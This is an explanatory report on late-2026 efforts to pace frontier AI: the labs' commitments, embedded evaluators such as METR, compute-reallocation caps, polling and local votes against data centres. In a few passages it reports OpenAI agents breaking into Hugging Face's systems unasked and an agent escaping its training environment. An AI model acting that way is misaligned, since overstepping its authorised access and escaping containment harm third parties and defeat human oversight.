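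*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Burnham's four guardrails for AI. People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers must disclose risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good. He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency. The guardrails don't limit AI's capability or include consequences for companies that ignore them.

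*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that, during a week of the General Assembly in September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. The Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them.

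China already regulates AI at home. Since 2023, companies have had to assess the security of many chatbots and register their algorithms before offering them to the public, though these rules are mostly about content. In 2025, China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping as believing that AI will "always remain under human control", and a foreign ministry spokesman who condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response to an essay by Amodei. These remarks don't commit China to anything, though they are compatible with wanting a treaty.

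### The Trump administration's position

President Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Asked about experts' warnings, he replied that the United States was leading China. His officials had given fuller reasons in 2025. Vice-President JD Vance said in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He told *The New York Times* he worried that Americans would end up dependent on Chinese AI if America paused and China did not. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

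These reasons count against different policies. Vance's worry about China is a strong objection to a pause by the United States alone, but it supports a verified agreement that also binds China. The objection to international bodies applies to such an agreement, though the two governments might avoid that objection by carrying out the inspections themselves. The administration has also been less hostile to intervention in practice than in its speeches, as the export-control action and the hotline show. It seems to want the power to hold back a particular model when national security is at stake, without accepting a general limit on American companies.

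### Can a ban answer its critics?

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make AI safe. He proposes laws that would slow development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit, like a ban, fails if rivals ignore it, so his proposal needs much of the same verification. He wants the United States to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls.

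Rivalry with China is the most serious obstacle to a slowdown. If the United States and China both fear the danger enough, proof that one has slowed can be enough to make the other slow too. But a freeze would preserve the American lead in chips and models, so Chinese leaders might see it as a trap. They would probably want something in return, such as access to AI services or an end to some export controls. American leaders would have to believe that inspectors had found China's chips.

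Secret projects would be easier to police at first than later. A hidden site training models at 2026 scale would need thousands of chips and enough electricity to attract notice, and its builders would have to keep many employees quiet for years. Enforcers don't need to catch every small violation if each would take years to produce anything dangerous, but better algorithms would gradually shorten that time.

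A body strong enough to enforce the ban might also abuse its power. Whoever controls the register of chips could let favoured companies or armies continue, and monitoring researchers could suppress legitimate work. ControlAI's draft tries to limit this danger by applying its prohibitions to the British state as well as companies. Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that the race is already concentrating power in a few companies, but that doesn't make an international inspectorate trustworthy. The secrecy of the American framework is a reason to require any such body to publish its rules and decisions.

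The cost in lost benefits could be enormous. About 62 million people die each year, and a superintelligence that cured most diseases would save many of them. Suppose, very generously, that it would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then cost 62 million lives. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so the delay would still save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than:

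62 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.75 percentage points

To be worthwhile, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 7.5 percentage points. The case for delay therefore depends on how much safer people could make AI in the extra time, since merely postponing the risk would not reduce it. A delay that gave researchers time to learn how to control superintelligent machines could easily be worthwhile.

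## Can the companies slow themselves down?

A frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models, can slow its own research without a law requiring it. Vinge's argument implies that its rivals would then overtake it. The events of autumn 2026 are a partial test of this, because several labs said they wanted to slow down and some took small steps to do so.

On 11 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed the idea. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said the shift towards safety would have drawbacks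 but would be worth it.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. The break-in did little harm, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He saw the problem as wider than OpenAI, since Anthropic and others had had similar but less severe incidents.

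He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
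3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He distinguishes this from a pause because companies would keep training models and making technical progress. He thinks the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous agents behave. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

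The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a company that must satisfy an evaluator before it trains its next model is paused until it does.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic acted on the first step fairly quickly. By mid-October it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

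METR's first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is useful and suggests that METR was willing to contradict its host.

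Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That reason makes sense if the aim is to slow the race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would also give it. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

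The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

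The comparison with banks does fail here, because METR can tell the public that Anthropic has broken a promise but can't fine the company or stop a training run. Its reports could still matter to competitors, who need to know whether Anthropic is really slowing down before they slow down too.

Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

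### OpenAI's proposal for limits

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from its restricted training environment. The company says the pause had "a real competitive cost".

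On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

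They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N points in a text, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and tends to fall steadily as models grow, which makes it attractive for setting thresholds.

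Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a limit on intelligence. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that labs would find it hard to compare scores and that perplexity misses much of what models gain by reasoning step by step, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. There is also no perplexity score that naturally corresponds to human intelligence. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than people did, though the models were far less intelligent in most other ways.

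The post is a statement of principle. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Amodei published his second essay on the same day as OpenAI's post. It proposes a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He wants states to remain free to impose stricter rules, and he wants companies that comply with the law to remain open to lawsuits over harm they cause.

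The essay also lists steps that Anthropic has taken without waiting for Congress, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*:

- It has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better programs for detecting misuse.
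- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones.

Unlike OpenAI's pause in September, Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is substantial for Anthropic's position but small compared with the pace of the field. By Anthropic's own figures, the length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months, so six weeks is about a third of a doubling. The actual effect is smaller still, because the company can keep improving its existing models during the delay.

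In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last. The 14-day wait sets a minimum time between generations, so there could be no more than 26 a year. If each were 10% more capable than the one before, capability could grow at most about twelvefold in a year. The wait has little effect for now because new models arrive months apart. It would matter only during an explosion, and only if older models could not do the same research during the wait. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen it.

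Meanwhile the companies kept releasing better models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month. Fable 5.2 did about twice as well on the Remote Labor Index as September's Claude Opus 5.5. The day before the two companies published their statements, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the ability of its Gemini models. These releases give no sign that AI had slowed down by December, though they don't prove that the promises were insincere, because companies had presumably begun much of the work before September.

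| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Working since October | METR's conclusions, but not most of the evidence |
| Delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run | Under way until at least January | Mainly Anthropic's word, though METR's team could confirm it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted as an experiment | The same |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Carried out, according to OpenAI | OpenAI's own account |
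| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Promised in September | Depends on the access OpenAI gives |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Proposed, with no first threshold | Nothing yet |

### A cap on compute for research

Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, have made a more measurable proposal. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor verify it, and then move most of it away from research that makes AI more capable. The disclosure would work as follows:

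1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the time it takes and its purpose.
2. It classifies each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable. Experiments, data preparation and training count, and so do AI agents that help with them. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capability research.
3. It publishes the share of compute that goes to each use.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

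Dean and Larsen suggest that each company publish disclosures every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as something other than capability research. They would first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then later move them to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial reports.

Their illustration of a company before and after such a change looks like this:

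| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These examples are invented, and the columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. The "before" company also trains on some of its customers' use, which brings its total for capabilities to 66%.

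Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The estimate holds only if all the leading companies comply, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Reducing the share from 66% to 15% cuts the compute for capability research by a factor of 4.4. A company whose total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's computing bill does, would make up the difference in about 13 months. With 2.5-fold growth, it would take about 19 months.

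The cap would restrict automated researchers as well as experiments, because both run on chips. This is an advantage over limiting experiments alone, since nobody knows how well automated researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. But the cap would not limit how much better the software gets. If the returns to research are high enough for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, a smaller stock would only delay the explosion.

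Auditing errors would also shorten the delay. Dean and Larsen think additional checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies were under strong pressure to misreport. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, and the delay in the simple calculation would fall from 13 months to about 10.

Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to set up a more durable system, such as MIRI's proposed treaty. Their plan would at least be cheaper for companies than a halt. In their example, the compute available to paying customers grows by a factor of more than two and a half.

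### Rivals, investors and antitrust law

Competition has already led one company to abandon such a promise. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

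This is close to what Vinge would have predicted, and it fits the version of the race game in which a player holds back only if it is confident enough that the others will. By November Anthropic was acting alone again, but on a scale of weeks and with measures it could easily reverse. If a company accepted Larsen and Dean's one-year delay alone, every rival only a few months behind would overtake it.

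American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce, so an agreement among the companies to delay better models could look like a cartel, whatever its purpose. Amodei therefore wants the US government to grant a waiver. Companies can probably publish their compute use or let evaluators in without a waiver, since each can decide to do so on its own.

A waiver would not make the companies agree. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took his employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it predicts that he will have difficulty getting every frontier developer to accept the same one. Companies that are behind have the most reason to refuse, because keeping everyone in their current positions would benefit the leaders most.

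Investors add to the pressure. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) points out that Amodei's second essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit, but shareholders can still sell if growth disappoints. OpenAI delayed its listing, which spares it some of this pressure for now, but it still needs outside money to pay for its chips.

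### Should the companies write the limits?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he objects that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to list its shares while Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf allows that the concern may be genuine, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. He argues that a company's moral concern and self-interest conflict, so the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself.

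The November essay partly answers this objection by asking Congress to bind every company, including Anthropic. Altman and Brockman similarly call for common standards, arguing that cautious companies will otherwise fall behind. A legislator can accept that argument and still be wary of the details, because the people who know most about how to limit AI work for the companies that the limits would affect. Rules that suit the leading companies could also keep smaller competitors out.

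Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks Amodei's plans are too weak. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them. For example, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in those practices. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

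In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats that admission as the problem. Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers its best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Copying those practices may make up for the lost time if Amodei is right that good practice can make the risks very small, but not if Mowshowitz is right. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has yet tried to control a system far more intelligent than people. Mowshowitz does support several of Amodei's requests to Congress, including leaving states free to regulate frontier AI.

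On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the retreat in February. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included safety researchers who want slower AI development and accelerationists who want it faster, so the signatures are better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of support for any particular limit.

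Amodei answers such criticism partly by citing his worry about authoritarian states. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would convince the company of that, so METR's evaluators couldn't check whether it was keeping this promise.

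## Can public opposition stop it?

Laws and company promises both depend partly on what the public will accept. People who want AI to slow down can act in four main ways:

- They can vote for politicians who promise to limit AI development.
- They can keep data centres out of their area, which leaves less compute for research if the owners can't build elsewhere.
- Researchers can refuse to build more capable systems, which reduces research effort.
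- Customers and workers can refuse to use AI, which reduces the revenue that pays for chips.

### What Americans want

Most of the best polling is American. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the polling partnership AP-NORC. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports one by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and YouGov (2026) asked similar questions.

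| Pollster, 2026 dates and sample | Question in outline | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 29 May to 1 June, US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 65%, about right 22%, too slowly 1% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too quickly 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Which of four options is closest to what US AI companies should do? | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
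| Bryson Gillette, late September, 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | Opposed 58% |

Support for slowing down is strong, but support for stopping depends on how the question is asked. Only 30% chose to stop when Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. Nearly three quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have endorsed both. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its results warrant some caution.

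Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports even stronger support for the bill to ban superintelligence. Support for a particular bill usually depends a good deal on how the pollster describes it, and would probably fall if opponents ran a well-funded campaign against it.

Rivalry with China seems to worry voters less than it worries the Trump administration. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But Chinese opinion is much more favourable to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans.

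### From opinion to votes

AI is still a secondary issue in elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8–12 October. Thirty-five percent named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the Iran war.

Data centres may matter more to voters than AI in general. According to exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), they were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important issue. Most Republicans opposed having one built nearby, but most still voted for Republican candidates.

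Voters also have no obvious party to choose. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. A politician who ignores the public's wish for slower AI therefore risks fewer votes than the polls suggest.

Protest groups try to draw attention to the issue. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international pause. In 2025 about 60 British politicians signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment. Members of a more confrontational group, Stop AI, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's. Neither company stopped its research in response.

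Legislators in both countries have since proposed bans on superintelligence. The protesters' influence is hard to judge, because the Hugging Face break-in and warnings from company leaders also made such proposals seem more reasonable.

### The November votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, local voters in ten American states decided 41 measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

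Ohio had 21 of the measures. Illinois had seven, some of them only advisory. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans, including Piqua and Urbana. Four others, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. An AI research site normally needs far more than that, so both kinds of ban affect frontier labs in much the same way.

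*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results mainly to anger about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Black environmental organisations had been fighting such projects for years. Trapnell adds noise and the land the buildings take up, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions local control. An AP-NORC poll described in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

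None of these reasons is about superintelligence, although 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A company can answer objections about bills and water without making its AI any less capable, for example by paying for its own power stations and grid connections or using a cooling system that needs less water. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, as saying that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." If voters object mainly to having a data center near them, a company may be able to win acceptance for it somewhere else.

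### How much capacity could such votes block?

The IEA has counted 93 large AI sites, which should have an average capacity of about 540 megawatts. If one in ten of the 40 places that voted against data centres would otherwise have got a site of that size, the votes would affect about 2 gigawatts, or 4% of the IEA's total. If half would have got one, the share would be about 22%. Both figures are guesses, but the lower one seems more realistic because many of these places are small towns and most large projects are elsewhere.

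The effect on AI progress depends on how fast compute is growing. If opposition permanently removes a fraction f of the capacity that companies would otherwise have, and capacity grows by a factor of g each year, then:

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln g

The table uses two growth rates. The faster, 2.5-fold a year, is the recent growth in AI chip sales. The slower, about 1.74-fold a year, matches the sixteenfold increase over five years implied by the IEA's electricity forecast.

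| Capacity permanently lost | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay at 1.74-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 7 days |
| 4% | 16 days | 27 days |
| 20% | 3 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 15 months |

These delay estimates hold only if none of the capacity moves. If companies rebuilt three quarters of it elsewhere, a 4% loss would shrink to 1%, though the move would also take time. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so 40 refusals leave many other places to try, though far fewer have enough land and a strong enough grid connection. Refusals could also spread. According to Trapnell, 71% of Ohioans favour a temporary ban on new data centres.

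Earlier evidence also suggests that opposition delays more than it prevents. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local resistance, found that opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed $46 billion over about two years to March 2025. Both figures are small next to the $410 billion that four technology companies invested in 2025 alone.

Companies can also build abroad. A campus planned in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among its first users, would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, more than twice the lower estimate of the capacity affected by the November votes. The American government would have to approve the export of the chips, so it could block such projects if it agreed with the voters.

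### When higher authorities overrule local ones

A local ban lasts only as long as courts and higher levels of government allow it. In 2014 voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking within the city. Six months later, the state legislature took away cities' power to impose such bans.

Local opposition has already failed to block some data centres. In 2025, the board of Saline Township in Michigan voted against rezoning land for a data centre of more than a gigawatt for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, the township settled, and the project went ahead. In Britain, ministers approved a data centre at Abbots Langley that the local council had refused.

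Officials take a greater risk in overruling voters who can also vote them out. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Texas elected several Democrats who had campaigned against the data-centre boom. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called on her opponent to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a state sales-tax exemption projected to cost almost $3.3 billion. Companies have planned some of their largest sites in Texas, so a statewide moratorium there would matter much more than one in Piqua.

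### Researchers who refuse

Few people can do frontier AI research, so their refusal to do it could in principle have a large effect. In the growth model used earlier, progress depends on research effort raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, losing a tenth of the researchers slows progress by about 5%, and losing half of them slows it by about 29%. Progress would slow more if the best researchers were the ones who left.

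Scientists have agreed to pause research before. In 1974 Paul Berg and other molecular biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers around the world seem to have complied until scientists at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. The field was small, and the pause lasted only a few months.

Refusal has been less effective in AI. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract expire, but other companies took over the work. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because of disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

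AI workers can change a company's decisions when nearly all of them act together. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within five days. But the employees were defending the company's leadership and the value of their shares, and had no wish to slow its research.

Frontier-lab employees have also signed an open letter on pacing. Such a letter can inform legislators and support executives who already want to slow down, but it doesn't reduce research effort if the signers keep working. Resigning does reduce it, but the company then loses some of its most cautious people, including those best placed to notice a danger.

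Automation is weakening this form of resistance. OpenAI's agents already work about three times as many hours as its staff, so losing half the staff would cut total labour by only about 12% if the agents carried on as before. For now, that figure understates the damage, because agents often need human help with longer tasks. Researchers who plan to refuse later may find that the company no longer needs them.

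### Users and workers who refuse

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them dislike where it is going. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. Gallup (2026) reports the same pattern among young adults, and that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year.

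A boycott would slow development by reducing what companies can spend on chips. Permanently cutting that spending by a fifth would delay development by three to five months, the same as losing a fifth of capacity. A consumer boycott is unlikely to cut spending by that much. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying for it in 2025, and when non-paying users leave, the company can use the chips that served them for research. A boycott of one company may also send its customers to a rival.

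Unionized workers can resist automation more effectively than consumers can. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in 2024. Their new contract bars fully automated equipment until 2030.

Union agreements protect particular jobs and can delay the use of AI in an industry for years. They hardly affect AI research, which depends mostly on programming and running experiments, because few people who do that work belong to a union. In the United States, only about 6% of all private-sector workers are union members.

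### Would lost jobs strengthen the opposition?

Fear of losing work is already growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. According to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*, Quinnipiac found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. The concern crosses party lines. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to make protecting workers a high priority.

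Large job losses would probably make AI a more important issue in elections. They would also affect office workers, who tend to vote at high rates and know how to organise. But if companies shrink by not hiring, protesters have no closed factory to rally around, and the people who weren't hired may not know that AI was the reason.

The response might also come too late. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, but the United States didn't impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018. An intelligence explosion could take much less time. People who lose their jobs may also demand a share of the profits from AI instead of a halt to its development, which would give the government a reason to keep those profits growing.

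### What opposition has changed so far

Opposition has changed where companies build. After people in Memphis complained about pollution from the gas turbines at xAI's first data centre, the company put turbines for its second across the state line in Mississippi. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another site nearby.

Public opposition has also affected design and cost. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data-centre project in 2025, partly because of the water it would use in a desert. The developer pursued the project outside the city's control and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water but more electricity. If Texas ends its tax exemption, building there will cost more too. Delays are harder to measure, but opposition has probably delayed the industry as a whole by weeks so far.

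There is little sign that opposition has changed the kind of AI companies are trying to build. OpenAI and Anthropic took small steps to slow down in autumn 2026, but they cited dangerous behaviour by AI agents and the speed of automated research. A state or national moratorium would be a much bigger test of public opposition than any of the local votes. The first chance for one may come in January 2027, when Hinojosa takes office and the Texas legislature meets.
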